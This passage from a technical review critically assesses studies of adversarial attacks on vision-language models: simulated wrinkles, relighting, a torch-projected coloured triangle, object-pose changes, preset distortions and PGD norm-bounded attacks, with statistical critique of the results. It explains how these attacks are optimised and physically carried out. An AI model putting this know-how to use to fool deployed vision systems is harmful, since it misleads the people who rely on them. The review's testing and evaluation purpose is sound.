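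| LLaVA-1.6, questions | 64 | 47 | 40 | 17 | 7 |
| OpenFlamingo, questions | 45 | 20 | 14 | 25 | 6 |
| BLIP-2 with ViT-G, questions | 54 | 32 | 28 | 22 | 4 |
| InstructBLIP, questions | 68 | 45 | 41 | 23 | 4 |

Random wrinkles account for 45 of the 54 points OpenCLIP loses and for nearly all of the loss in LLaVA-1.6's captions. The main exception is LLaVA-1.5's answers, where the search adds almost as much damage as the random wrinkles do.

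OpenAI's CLIP mislabelled 47% of photographs with random wrinkles and 58% after a search of up to 350 tries. How to interpret these figures depends on what "random" means, which is not defined. If it means one wrinkle per photograph, chosen without using the model's output, the results make sense only if the photographs differ sharply in how vulnerable they are to wrinkles. The search should fool the model on nearly every photograph that a single random wrinkle can spoil, so almost all of the 47% should fall within the 58%. A single random wrinkle would then cause an error about 80% of the time on those vulnerable photographs, while the model would still label the other 42% correctly after the whole search.

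Such a split is possible, since some photographs show a large, unmistakable object, and Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that failures cluster in certain images. But the numbers would look much the same if "random" meant the best of many random tries. The second-to-last column of the table would then already include a crude search, and the result would be weak evidence about everyday wrinkles. Anyone reporting a random version should give the number of draws per photograph and the average accuracy over all of them.

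If "random" does mean a single draw, the finding is more worrying for ordinary users than for people concerned about attackers, because the model loses 40 points to an arbitrary wrinkle that no attacker chose. But the result applies only to this mixture of bending and shading, at the strengths Hu and colleagues chose.

### Are wrinkles worse than lighting?

Hu and colleagues conclude that wrinkles do more damage than lighting or shadow attacks, but their comparison includes no norm-bounded attack. On question answering, LLaVA-1.5 scores 45 with the most damaging wrinkles and 48 with the lighting chosen by search. That three-point gap could be due to chance if the model answered only a small number of questions.

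Hu and colleagues do not say how many questions the test had, but it was probably 100, unless someone rounded the scores to whole percentages before printing them with two decimals. Every question score is a whole percentage. With 300 questions, only a third of the possible scores are whole percentages, and the chance that all six best-wrinkle scores would be whole is about 1 in 700.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew a new set of questions of the same kind. For a proportion p of correct answers to n questions, it is

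$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 45%, this gives 5.0 points with 100 questions and 2.9 points with 300. The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If the two sets of answers were independent, its standard error would be

$$SE_{diff} = \sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{n} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{n}},$$

which is 7.1 points with 100 questions and 4.1 with 300. A rough 95% range for the wrinkles' lead of three points therefore runs from −11 to 17 with 100 questions, and from −5 to 11 with 300. Both ranges include zero and a sizeable lead for lighting.

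The evidence for a drop from the clean score is much stronger. LLaVA-1.5 drops by 23 points, and the standard error would be 6.8 points even if there were only 100 questions. The drop is more than three standard errors in all six models.

Wrinkles come out ahead of lighting on questions in all six models, by three to six points. This consistency is some evidence of a real difference, but weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Four of the models saw the same set of wrinkled images, and presumably all six answered the same questions, so a few unrepresentative photographs could affect several scores at once. No single model's gap reaches two standard errors, even with 300 questions.

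A paired test would use the data better. Both attacks start from the same photographs and questions, so the questions that a model gets right under both attacks, or wrong under both, do not help rank the attacks. McNemar's test uses only the remaining questions. It compares the number that the model gets right under lighting and wrong under wrinkles with the number that go the other way, and gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if both directions were equally likely.

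With 100 questions, a gap of three points means that the number of questions the model gets wrong only under the first attack is three higher than the number it gets wrong only under the second. The strongest evidence that the first attack does more damage would be a split of three to none. Even that wouldn't be enough to establish the claim, because two equally damaging attacks would produce a split at least that lopsided a quarter of the time. With 300 questions, the same gap means a difference of nine, and the strength of the evidence depends on the split. Equally damaging attacks would produce a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 about 5% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 40 to 31 about a third of the time. This test requires the individual answers under both attacks, so it can't be run from the published averages.

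Results on the other tasks are mixed. On labels, where both studies used 300 photographs, wrinkles lead by 18 points on EVA-CLIP, which is about five standard errors, but by only three points on OpenCLIP, which could easily be chance. On captions, wrinkles lead on OpenFlamingo and both LLaVA models by more than sampling error can explain, but these leads depend on scoring that may have changed between the studies.

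The evidence supports the claim that wrinkles at these settings cause large losses, at least comparable to those from Liu and colleagues' lighting attack. More data wouldn't settle whether wrinkles or lighting are worse in general, because each study chose how strong its changes could be and there is no common scale for comparing a crease with a change in lighting. With wider limits, the lighting attack might cause the larger losses.

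### What GPT-4 can get wrong as a judge

*Advdreamer Unveils* (2025) studies objects seen from unusual angles and shares several authors with the lighting study. It includes the full prompts for a similar pair of judges, one for captions and one for answers, which show how much the judges' verdicts depend on the wording.

For captions, the researchers gave GPT-4 the model's caption and ten reference captions, without the picture, and asked it to score the model's caption from 0 to 10 on accuracy, confidence of tone and overall consistency, then give a total. A confident but false caption can score quite well. If a model describes two apples in an empty bedroom and gets 1 for accuracy, 10 for tone and 1 for consistency, its total is 12 out of 30, or 40%. A caption that correctly says "perhaps a bird" loses marks for being cautious. If wrinkles make a model more hesitant, its score falls even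 when its descriptions stay correct.

A judge that sees only the reference captions also cannot give credit for correct details missing from them. For example, a wrinkled photograph of a bus may look like a crumpled poster of a bus. A caption that mentions the poster arguably describes the new image better than one that mentions only the bus, but the references describe the original photograph and don't mention a poster.

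To grade answers to questions in *Advdreamer Unveils*, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with ten human answers and gives it a 1 or a 0, without seeing the picture or the question. Short answers such as "two" are easy to check this way, but GPT-4 is more likely to misgrade a long answer that repeats part of the question or is only partly right. Rambling or broken text also scores 0, just as a misreading of the scene does. OpenFlamingo's score of 14 could therefore mean that it misunderstood the images or that it often stopped giving usable answers, and the raw answers would show which.

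Random mistakes by the judge would make the wrinkles look less harmful. If GPT-4 misjudged 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a true drop of 23 points would appear as about 21. Mistakes that occur more often with wrinkled images are a greater danger, because they can create a drop or enlarge one. To check for them, the tester should have people mark a sample of captions and answers without knowing which images were wrinkled, then compare the judge's error rates for wrinkled and unwrinkled images.

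### Natural-looking and recognisable

GPT-4o rated the images' naturalness on a four-point scale. Images with the best wrinkles averaged between 2.29 and 2.72, depending on the CLIP model, compared with 3.65 for the original photographs and 2.11 to 2.17 for the lighting changes found by search. The wrinkled images were therefore rated somewhat more natural than the relit ones but clearly less natural than the originals, which is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' description of the changes as visually subtle. If the scale runs from 1 to 4, the wrinkles lowered the average rating of the OpenCLIP images by almost half of the scale's range.

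Liu and colleagues wrote the rating prompt to assess whether an image's lighting looked natural, but Hu and colleagues followed the same protocol for images that are also bent. GPT-4o's score also combines visual naturalness, physical consistency and how likely the image seems to be an attack, so readers can't tell which of these lowered it.

GPT-4o's ratings also differ a good deal from people's. For *Advdreamer Unveils*, volunteers rated 175 images from 0 to 4, and GPT-4o came within one point of them only 65% of the time. Two raters choosing scores at random would come that close 52% of the time. Averaging over many images makes ratings steadier but does not remove a consistent bias for or against a certain kind of change.

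Even the averages seem unstable. Random wrinkles scored 2.47 in the Meta-CLIP column and 2.89 in the EVA-CLIP column. If nobody used the CLIP models to choose these wrinkles, the two columns contain the same kind of image and should have nearly the same average. With 300 ratings in each, the gap is more than three standard errors even if the ratings were spread as widely as a scale from 1 to 4 allows. The scores for random lighting changes, which Liu and colleagues made without optimisation, vary similarly, from 2.24 to 2.56. Either GPT-4o's marking drifted, or it rated far fewer than 300 images, or the random images depended on the CLIP model. The smallest lead of wrinkles over lighting, 0.18 points on OpenCLIP, is well below this unexplained variation.

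Hu and colleagues do not report checking whether people can still answer the questions when the photographs are wrinkled, which is the most important gap in the study. In such a check, each person would see only one version of each photograph, original or wrinkled, so that they could not answer from memory. They would name the main object and answer the same questions as the models. People's results on the originals are needed too, because some questions are unclear even without wrinkles.

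If people's accuracy fell only from 90% to 88%, nearly all of LLaVA-1.5's 23-point drop would come from failing on scenes that remain clear to people. If people's accuracy fell to 70%, the images would have lost much of the information needed to answer the questions, and less of the drop would be due to the model. Comparing overall percentages is not enough, because people and models may fail on different questions. The best score counts only the questions that most people still answer correctly on the wrinkled version. For example, the picture with the three animals would stay in the test if most people still saw three.

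### Older models

The six models that write text date from 2023 and early 2024 and are small compared with the leading systems of 2026. Their results are good evidence about systems built on the same CLIP encoders, many of which are still used in research, but weak evidence about newer models with other encoders and much more training.

The attack in *Advdreamer Unveils* gives some idea of how much the choice of model can matter. It succeeded on 82% of images with OpenCLIP and 81% with BLIP-2, but on 42% with Qwen-VL, an early model from Alibaba, and 38% with GPT-4o. Even 38% is high, and GPT-4o is no longer a recent model. The images showed objects from unusual angles, so the percentages may not hold for wrinkles. Hu and colleagues could have begun to test this, since they sent their wrinkled images to GPT-4o, but they report only its judgments of how natural the images looked, and no captions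 or answers.

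## Testing lighting, pose and everyday distortions

In Hu and colleagues' tests, random wrinkles caused most of the drop in performance, before any search for more harmful ones. Other researchers have reported results for both random and searched changes in lighting and pose, so readers can check whether the same is true there. Saxena and colleagues tested newer models on a long list of preset distortions, without a search.

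### Relighting a whole photograph

Liu and colleagues put three imaginary lamps into each photograph for their Illumination Transformation Attack. Each lamp has a position (x, y), an intensity I between 0.5 and 1 and a radius r between 10 and 50, so the search controls 12 numbers. The light at a point z is the sum over the lamps:

$$F(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{3} I_i\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-(x_i,y_i)\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right).$$

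If r is in pixels, the widest and brightest lamp contributes 1 at its centre, 0.61 at 50 pixels away and 0.14 at 100 pixels. The method passes the pattern to IC-Light, a generative model that redraws a photograph as it might look under different lighting, instead of simply brightening these areas. Liu and colleagues argue that this keeps the result realistic because IC-Light has learned how light behaves in real scenes.

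The search uses an algorithm with the name CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the 12 numbers and draws 20 lighting set-ups from it in each round. After scoring them, it moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones and stretches it in the directions that worked. It repeats this for up to 200 rounds. The score has three parts:

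$$L_{total} = L_{adv} + 0.1\,L_{perc} + 0.01\,L_{dis}.$$

L_adv is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, as in the wrinkle search. L_perc is the LPIPS distance from the original photograph, and L_dis penalises lamps less than 50 apart. The printed formula cannot be right, because it adds all three terms, while the attack has to make L_adv large and keep the two penalties small. Maximising the sum would reward images that look unlike the original, and minimising it would make CLIP more confident in the correct label. The code presumably reverses one of the signs, and anyone rebuilding the attack would have to do the same.

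The table shows how many points each model lost on captioning and question answering. For Liu and colleagues' lighting, it separates the loss that random lighting causes from the extra loss that the search adds. The triangle columns show the results of Zhao and colleagues' attack with a coloured spot of light.

| Model | Captions: random lighting | Captions: added by search | Captions: triangle | Questions: random lighting | Questions: added by search | Questions: triangle |
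|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 22.4 | 9 | 11 | 44 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 15.8 | 14 | 7 | 38 |
| OpenFlamingo | 3.8 | 12.4 | 28.5 | 5 | 21 | 42 |
| BLIP-2 with ViT-L | 7.7 | 6.5 | 21.2 | 15 | 10 | 57 |
| BLIP-2 with ViT-G | 5.5 | 7.5 | 25.1 | 3 | 18 | 44 |
| InstructBLIP | 7.5 | 5.8 | 17.1 | 11 | 13 | 53 |

Random lighting lowered the six models' scores on questions by an average of 9.5 points, and the search for harmful lighting lowered them by another 13.3. For captions, the average drops were 6.2 and 7.5. The search therefore caused more than half of the total drop, unlike with wrinkles, probably partly because Liu and colleagues' search was much longer. Harmful lighting may also be rarer than harmful wrinkles at the strengths each group chose.

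Some of the accuracy loss may come from IC-Light redrawing the photographs rather than from the new lighting. GPT-4o rated even the randomly relit photographs as clearly less natural than the originals. Those images were not designed to fool a model, so IC-Light itself seems to leave visible traces. A tester can measure their effect by having IC-Light redraw each photograph under lighting close to the original. Any loss of accuracy on those images could not be attributed to the change in lighting. Liu and colleagues do not report such a control.

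### Following gradients through the relighting model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, attack captioning and question answering with the same relighting model but give the attacker more power. Their method, LightD, uses GPT-4o to suggest two colours and a direction for the light based on the photograph. A simple function blends the colours smoothly into a lighting image, and IC-Light relights the photograph to match it. LightD then follows gradients to adjust first the colours and the balance between them, and then the individual pixels of the lighting image.

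Liu and colleagues chose a gradient-free search because they considered IC-Light unsuitable for gradient methods. Yang and colleagues, however, computed gradients through it. Their attack also needed gradients from the model under attack, which an outsider does not have for a commercial system.

The tests used 1,000 images from each dataset. On questions about COCO photographs, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 58.3% for BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, and from 56.8% to 40.3% for BLIP-2. The caption tests used CIDEr, which measures how much wording a caption shares with human-written ones and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. BLIP's CIDEr score on COCO fell from 1.36 to 0.50 and BLIP-2's from 1.33 to 0.81.

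In an ablation on BLIP-2, adjusting only the colours and their balance lowered CIDEr by 0.19, changing only the lighting image lowered it by 0.46, and doing both lowered it by 0.52. Most of the effect therefore depends on editing the lighting image pixel by pixel, which ordinary lamps cannot do. The loss of 0.19 is a better guide to the effect of changing lamp colour, although it too results from an attack. Using GPT-4o's suggestions instead of random starting colours lowered the final score only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.81.

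Yang and colleagues measured naturalness with NIQE, a formula that rates image quality without a reference picture and gives lower scores to better images. It is a poor guide here, since the attacked images scored better than the untouched photographs in the BLIP-2 captioning test on COCO (8.4 against 9.5). The untouched COCO photographs scored 5.8 in the BLIP test, which suggests that resizing or some other preparation step affects NIQE more than the attack does. Human ratings of naturalness would be more convincing.

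SemanticAdv, an older and simpler attack that alters an image's colours, lowered BLIP's accuracy on COCO questions to 61.2%, only three points above its accuracy under LightD. On DAQUAR, another set of questions about images, SemanticAdv hurt BLIP-2's performance more than LightD did. Testers who want to know whether lighting is a special weakness should therefore include a plain colour change for comparison.

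### A triangle of coloured light

Both relighting attacks exist only on a computer, but Zhao and colleagues designed an attack that someone could carry out with a torch, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out. The torch projects a triangle of coloured light onto the scene. Nine numbers describe the triangle: two for the centre of the circle its corners lie on, one for the circle's radius, three for the corners' angles on the circle and three for the colour.

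Realism depends on two limits. The radius may not exceed a fifth of the image's shorter side, and the transparency is fixed at 0.5. The largest triangle that fits in a circle of radius r is equilateral, with an area of about 1.3r², so it covers at most about 5% of a square image (1.3 × 0.2² = 0.052).

Zhao and colleagues searched with a genetic algorithm that tries to minimise

$$L = \log(p+\epsilon) - H,$$

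where p is the probability of the correct label, ε is a small constant and H is the entropy of all the label probabilities. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many labels, so the second term rewards confusion. The search stops as soon as the model's top label is wrong.

The triangle lowered scores far more than relighting the whole scene. CLIP accuracy fell to between 11% and 36%, depending on the version. The six models that write text lost 38 to 57 points on question answering, leaving them with scores from 26% for LLaVA-1.6 down to 3% for OpenFlamingo. In one example, a model that had correctly counted three bears answered that there were about 100.

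Scores this low need checking. The test includes yes-or-no questions such as "Is the pizza sitting on wood?", and a model that did not use the picture would get about half of these right. If they made up a third of the test, guessing on them alone would give a score of about 17%, yet BLIP-2 with ViT-L scored 6%. A small spot of light could push a model below guessing by making it detect things that are not there. The judge may also have marked broken or oddly worded answers as wrong. Running the same questions without images would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues do not report doing so. They also do not report results for random triangles, so readers cannot tell how much the search added.

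Another of their results is hard to explain. They compared a search that minimises p with one that minimises log(p + ε). Minimising p reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy to 44%, while minimising the logarithm reduced it to 31%, and the logarithm did better on all four CLIP models. But their algorithm chooses parents by tournament, taking a few candidates and keeping the best. Only the order of the scores matters, and taking the logarithm does not change it, so the two searches should perform equally well apart from luck. Either luck plays a large part in these results, or the two runs differed in some way that Zhao and colleagues do not mention.

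For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues measured the colour of the plastic sheet through the camera, searched for a triangle in that colour, cut out the shape and filmed the lit object for 5 to 7 seconds. In real scenes, the light led one model to describe a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others to mistake a backpack for a vase. For captions, they chose video frames in which the models had failed, so these examples don't show how often the light fools models.

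They did report the share of misclassified frames for the CLIP models, and the ranking differed between the digital and real attacks. OpenAI's CLIP was the easiest to fool digitally, with 11% accuracy, but was among the harder ones to fool with the real torch. EVA-CLIP showed the opposite pattern. The small number of filmed objects could explain the difference, as could the way the digital attack adds light. A search allowed to pick any colour can choose a dark one, and if the software averages that colour with the picture, it darkens a white wall, which a torch cannot do.

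### Turning and moving the object

AdvDreamer, the attack in *Advdreamer Unveils*, changes the pose of the main object. Six numbers describe the change: three angles of rotation, a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and a scale factor. Rotating an object in depth reveals sides that the photograph does not show, so the method has to invent them. It works in stages:

1. A segmentation model cuts out the main object, and a generative model fills the hole in the background.
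2. TripoSR, a model that builds a 3D shape from a single picture, reconstructs the object, and the software renders it in the new pose.
3. Another generative model puts the object back into the scene and adds suitable shadows.

The search again uses CMA-ES. To keep every pose within set limits, it searches over a variable z that can take any value and converts it with the function tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. If an angle were limited to 30 degrees either way, z = 1 would give 30 × 0.76, or about 23 degrees, and no value of z could take the angle past 30.

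Early versions of the search drifted towards misshapen objects, because these fool models easily. The researchers therefore trained a naturalness model on 120,000 generated images. GPT-4o had scored each one for visual realism and physical plausibility, and volunteers had checked and corrected the scores. In each round, the search picks the ten most damaging images and keeps the five that the naturalness model rates highest. The 15 rounds take about 17 minutes per photograph on one graphics card.

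With the naturalness model switched on, the average realism score rose from 1.60 to 2.52 and the average plausibility score from 1.39 to 2.57, while OpenCLIP's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 54.0%. GPT-4o gave the realism and plausibility scores and also supplied most of the naturalness model's training data, so the improvement in those scores partly shows that the model learned to match GPT-4o's ratings.

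The main results compare four conditions. "Random" is the average over ten random poses per photograph. The wrinkle and lighting studies define their random conditions less clearly. "Near the worst pose" is the average over ten poses drawn from the search's final distribution, and "worst pose" is the centre of that distribution.

| Model and task | Original | Random | Near the worst pose | Worst pose |
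|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, labels | 98.0 | 62.6 | 54.0 | 18.0 |
| BLIP-2 ViT-L/14, labels | 84.0 | 57.0 | 52.2 | 18.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 68.6 | 56.3 | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o, questions | 75.4 | 56.3 | 50.7 | 50.3 |

The worst pose lowered the labeling accuracy of the OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 models by 65 to 80 percentage points. But OpenCLIP was right 54% of the time near that pose, only nine points below its accuracy on random poses. The most damaging poses therefore seem to occupy small regions, and moving the camera slightly often restores the right answer.

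The pattern differs for question answering, where random poses lowered GPT-4o's score by 19 points and the search lowered it by only six more. The exact pose may have mattered so little because the attacker had no access to GPT-4o and searched against one of OpenAI's CLIP models instead. That cannot be the whole reason, because the search for LLaVA-1.5 used the model's own image encoder and still lowered its score by only another 2.5 points. Many questions can also be answered without naming the object, so a model may still answer correctly when the pose makes it mislabel the object.

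The researchers write that GPT-4o's performance on open-ended tasks falls by nearly 50%. On questions, the score fell by a third, from 75.4 to 50.3. On COCO captions, GPT-4's rating fell by 36%, while measures of overlap with human captions fell by 49% to 60%. The 50% figure therefore fits some of the caption measures but not the question results.

As with relighting, the pipeline itself could cause errors. A reconstruction from one photograph can get the back of a chair wrong or blur its texture, and a model may fail because of these flaws rather than the pose. Sending each object through the pipeline without turning it would separate the two causes, but the main results do not include this control.

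The researchers instead tested real objects, which is stronger evidence. They took 12 household and traffic objects that OpenCLIP recognised in their normal poses, used AdvDreamer to generate images of them in poses that caused errors, and then filmed the real objects in those poses. OpenCLIP misclassified every generated image but got 51% of the 3,807 video frames right. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 83% for normal poses, 25% for the generated images and 34% for the video frames. Unusual poses therefore cause errors with real objects too, though OpenCLIP's error rate was about half as high as on the generated images. The frames come from only 12 objects, so they are much weaker evidence than thousands of independent photographs would be.

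The researchers also collected 215 difficult images, some generated and some filmed, into a benchmark called MM3DTBench. Models either choose from a list of answers or describe the object freely. Most of the 13 models tested got less than half right, and Claude 3 got 30%. Because the images were selected for being hard, these scores are a poor guide to how often models fail on ordinary photographs. They are more useful for comparing models, as long as the search for hard images did not favour one model's encoder.

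### Forty-nine preset distortions

In VLM-RobustBench, by contrast, Saxena and colleagues applied the same distortions to every image. They used 42 types at three strengths each and seven that are either on or off, such as flipping the image, for a total of 133 settings. They tested 11 open models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3) and based their main averages on the nine that answer directly, without a long written chain of reasoning. The questions came from MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding, and MMMU-Pro, which asks university-level questions with ten options.

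Most mild distortions did almost nothing. On MMBench, 80% of the combinations of model and mild distortion cost at most one point. The exceptions were large and did not follow how bad the images look. Mild glass blur, which imitates a view through textured glass, cost an average of 8.1 points, while darkening a picture to a tenth of its brightness cost 1.6. This table gives the average loss for the three main Qwen3-VL models, in points:

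| Distortion | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging the image) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Shot noise (grain, as in low light) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 8.2 points on 869 questions under glass blur, a drop of about seven standard errors, which is too large to be chance. But the name "mild" may be misleading. Glass blur usually swaps nearby pixels and then smooths the result, and the published settings vary only the smoothing. A "stronger" version may therefore hide more of the swapping, which would explain why all three Qwen models did better as the supposed strength increased.

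Upsampling caused the largest loss on MMBench, between 26 and 34 points depending on the model, and is also the hardest result to interpret. Enlarging a picture destroys almost no information, so a model that shrinks it again should receive nearly the same input. Saxena and colleagues give only the enlargement factor, 6 at the strongest setting. If their software then crops the picture to its original size, only 1/36 of the scene is left, and a person would fail too. If it passes on the whole enlarged picture, the loss comes from how the models handle large images. Checking the altered images before citing this result would show which explanation is right.

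Elastic warping is the distortion most like the simulated wrinkles, since it also moves neighbouring parts of a picture by different amounts. The mild version lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point, and the strong version lowered them by about 25. These results do not support Saxena and colleagues' statement that even mild geometric distortion causes catastrophic failure, but they fit the broader finding that moving pixels does more harm than changing their brightness. Saxena and colleagues suspect this is related to how encoders cut images into patches.

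The wrinkle attack never dims any part of a picture below 40% of its brightness. Newer models lose only 1.6 points at 10% brightness, so uniform dimming probably explains little of the damage from wrinkles, though uneven shading might still matter and the wrinkle study used older models. Saxena and colleagues also report that strong darkening lowered the Qwen family's accuracy by 4.0 points, but this contradicts their own count of changed answers. Only about 3.1% of those models' answers went from right to wrong, so accuracy could not have fallen by more than about 3.1 points.

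Flipping a picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. Part of each drop may come from a fault in the test, because Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers even to questions about which object is higher or what colour a car is. A tester would have to remove or re-mark such questions to find the true loss.

Reasoning at length before answering did not make the models more robust. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that does this lost 30.8 points under strong upsampling, compared with 30.2 for the version that answers directly. Larger models were not reliably more robust either. The InternVL model with 14 billion parameters had a higher share of severe failures than the one with 8 billion.

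### How much of the picture's value is lost

A drop in accuracy is hard to compare across tests, because models can answer some questions without looking. Saxena and colleagues therefore ran every test without images as well. They define visual gain as the accuracy that the image adds:

$$VG = \text{Acc}_{clean} - \text{Acc}_{no\ image}.$$

The relative corruption error then expresses the drop Δ from a distortion as a share of that gain:

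$$RCE = \frac{\Delta}{VG} \times 100\%.$$

On MMBench, the nine models averaged 88.2% accuracy with clean images and 41.5% with no images, a visual gain of 46.7 points. The vertical flip lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, to 77.9%. The relative corruption error is therefore 10.3 / 46.7, or 22%, which means the flip removed about a fifth of the benefit of having the image. At 100%, a model would do no better than with no image, and above 100% it would do worse.

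On MMMU-Pro, the same flip lowered the score by only 4.2 points. The visual gain there was just 11.9 points, so the relative corruption error was 35%. Although the drop was smaller, the flip removed a larger share of what the images contributed.

Relative corruption error becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the images in MMMU-Pro. With 532 questions, the standard error of that gain could be as high as 2.7 points, so the true gain might be anywhere from about 2 to 12. The model lost 7.4 points to strong elastic warping, a relative corruption error of 104%. Saxena and colleagues describe this as a truly adversarial distortion, but if the visual gain were 12 points, the same loss would give an error of only 62%. The measure works well on MMBench, where all nine models gained more than 43 points from the images.

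### What real creases would add

The filmed objects in AdvDreamer's test were in unusual poses, and the torch test changed only the light. Neither involved creased material, so they cannot show how closely simulated wrinkles match real ones. Real creases do several things that Hu and colleagues' formulas leave out:

- A fold can hide part of a page completely. A smooth displacement field mostly squeezes the content together, so a reader may still be able to make it out.
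- Glossy paper reflects light and can turn black print white. The simulated shading multiplies each pixel by at most 1.2, so dark ink with a value of 20 never gets brighter than 24.
- One fold casts a shadow on the next, and the shadow moves when the lamp does. The simulated brightness depends only on height.
- Raised parts of the page are closer to the camera, so they look larger and may be out of focus. The camera also adjusts its exposure to the whole scene.

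Photographed documents would suit a better test, and WildDoc (2025) is a natural starting point. However, a lower score on photographed pages than on the digital originals could have causes other than creases, because taking a photograph also changes the lighting, angle and sharpness. A tester can isolate the effect of a crease by photographing each page flat, then creasing it and photographing it again with the same camera, lamp and position. Several photographs of the flat page would show how much the model's answers vary without a crease.

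The tests should also be run on newer models. Saxena and colleagues tested more recent models than the wrinkle, lighting and pose studies did, but only open ones with at most 30 billion parameters. Their results make it unlikely that the weakness is limited to older CLIP-based systems, but they do not show how well the leading commercial models of 2026 would perform on images of a bent page or a strange pose.

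### When to search and when not to

The choice between a searched and an unsearched test depends on what the tester needs to know. A company that wants to estimate how often its document reader will fail for ordinary customers needs an unsearched test with realistic conditions. A company worried about fraudsters creasing a form or moving a lamp until the reader makes a mistake needs a searched test.

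Random changes may be unrealistic. Customers rarely photograph documents upside down, but an average over Saxena and colleagues' 133 settings gives a vertical flip as much weight as mild compression. To estimate everyday failures, a tester should draw each type of change about as often as it occurs in practice, for instance by first measuring the tilt and brightness of a sample of customers' photographs.

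Testing random changes, without searching for the worst ones, can also put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model answers correctly under all of 300 independent random changes, its true failure rate under such changes is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in 300 tries more than 95% of the time. This does not rule out rare conditions that cause failures and that an attacker could find. A search can prove that such conditions exist by finding them, but a search that finds nothing may have been too short or too weak.

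When comparing two models, a tester should either use the same preset images for both or run a new search on each. Reusing images from a search against the first model would make the second look more robust than it is, because that search targeted only the first model's weak points.

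## Comparing wrinkles with norm-bounded perturbations

Hu and colleagues asked whether wrinkles expose weaknesses that ordinary pixel attacks miss, but they compared their wrinkles with two lighting attacks and a shadow attack, none of them norm-bounded. Beating these baselines does not show that wrinkles do more damage than norm-bounded attacks. They conclude that models are vulnerable to deformation "beyond additive noise", but they never tested additive noise. Two of the baselines were also easy to beat. In question answering, one of the lighting attacks left LLaVA-1.5's score unchanged at 68, and the shadow attack lowered it by one point.

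Other researchers have tested norm-bounded attacks on the same families of models, which makes a rough comparison possible.

### How projected gradient descent works

Most norm-bounded attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD) or a variant of it. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the model's loss L as large as possible, while no entry of δ exceeds the budget ε. The loss is a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the right answer y. Each step computes

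$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\right)\right),$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings the image back within the budget. In practice, the attacker does the following:

1. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Raise each value by α if its gradient is positive and lower it by α if its gradient is negative.
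4. Move any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat from the new image.

Take a pixel value of 120 with a budget of 4/255 and steps of 2/255. It can never go below 116 or above 124. With made-up gradients, four steps might go like this:

| Step | Value before | Gradient | Value after the step | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
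| 1 | 120 | +0.03 | 122 | 122 |
| 2 | 122 | +0.01 | 124 | 124 |
| 3 | 124 | +0.02 | 126 | 124 |
| 4 | 124 | −0.01 | 122 | 122 |

In step 3 the projection cancels the move. By step 4 all the other pixels have changed too, and raising this one no longer helps the attacker, so the attack lowers it again.

The method ignores the size of each gradient because the L-infinity norm gives every pixel value its own full allowance. For a small change, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each gradient g_i times its change δ_i. The largest possible sum is

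$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\sum_i g_i\delta_i = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|,$$

and the attacker reaches it by moving every value the full distance in the direction of its gradient's sign.

This is also why such small changes can have a large effect. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has n = 338,688 values. If all the gradients had the same size g, moving each value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign would raise the loss by nεg. Moving each value up or down by ε at random would typically change the loss by only √n εg, because most of the effects cancel out. The ratio is √n, or about 582. Real gradients differ in size, which lowers the ratio, but a random change within the budget still does very little harm compared with a computed one.

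### Attacks on the whole model

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo with full access to the gradients from the written answer back to the pixels. They used Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and ran it for 100 steps against each of several reference captions or answers. They then set aside the images on which the model already scored badly and attacked the rest again with more precise arithmetic. For question answering, they also ran attacks that push the model towards a chosen wrong answer.

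The table gives their results for the two models with the standard CLIP encoder. They scored captions with CIDEr, here multiplied by 100, and answers to questions by the percentage correct. The questions come from VQAv2, which covers everyday photographs, and TextVQA, which covers text that appears in pictures.

| Model and test | Unchanged images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
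| OpenFlamingo, COCO captions | 79.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 48.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO captions | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

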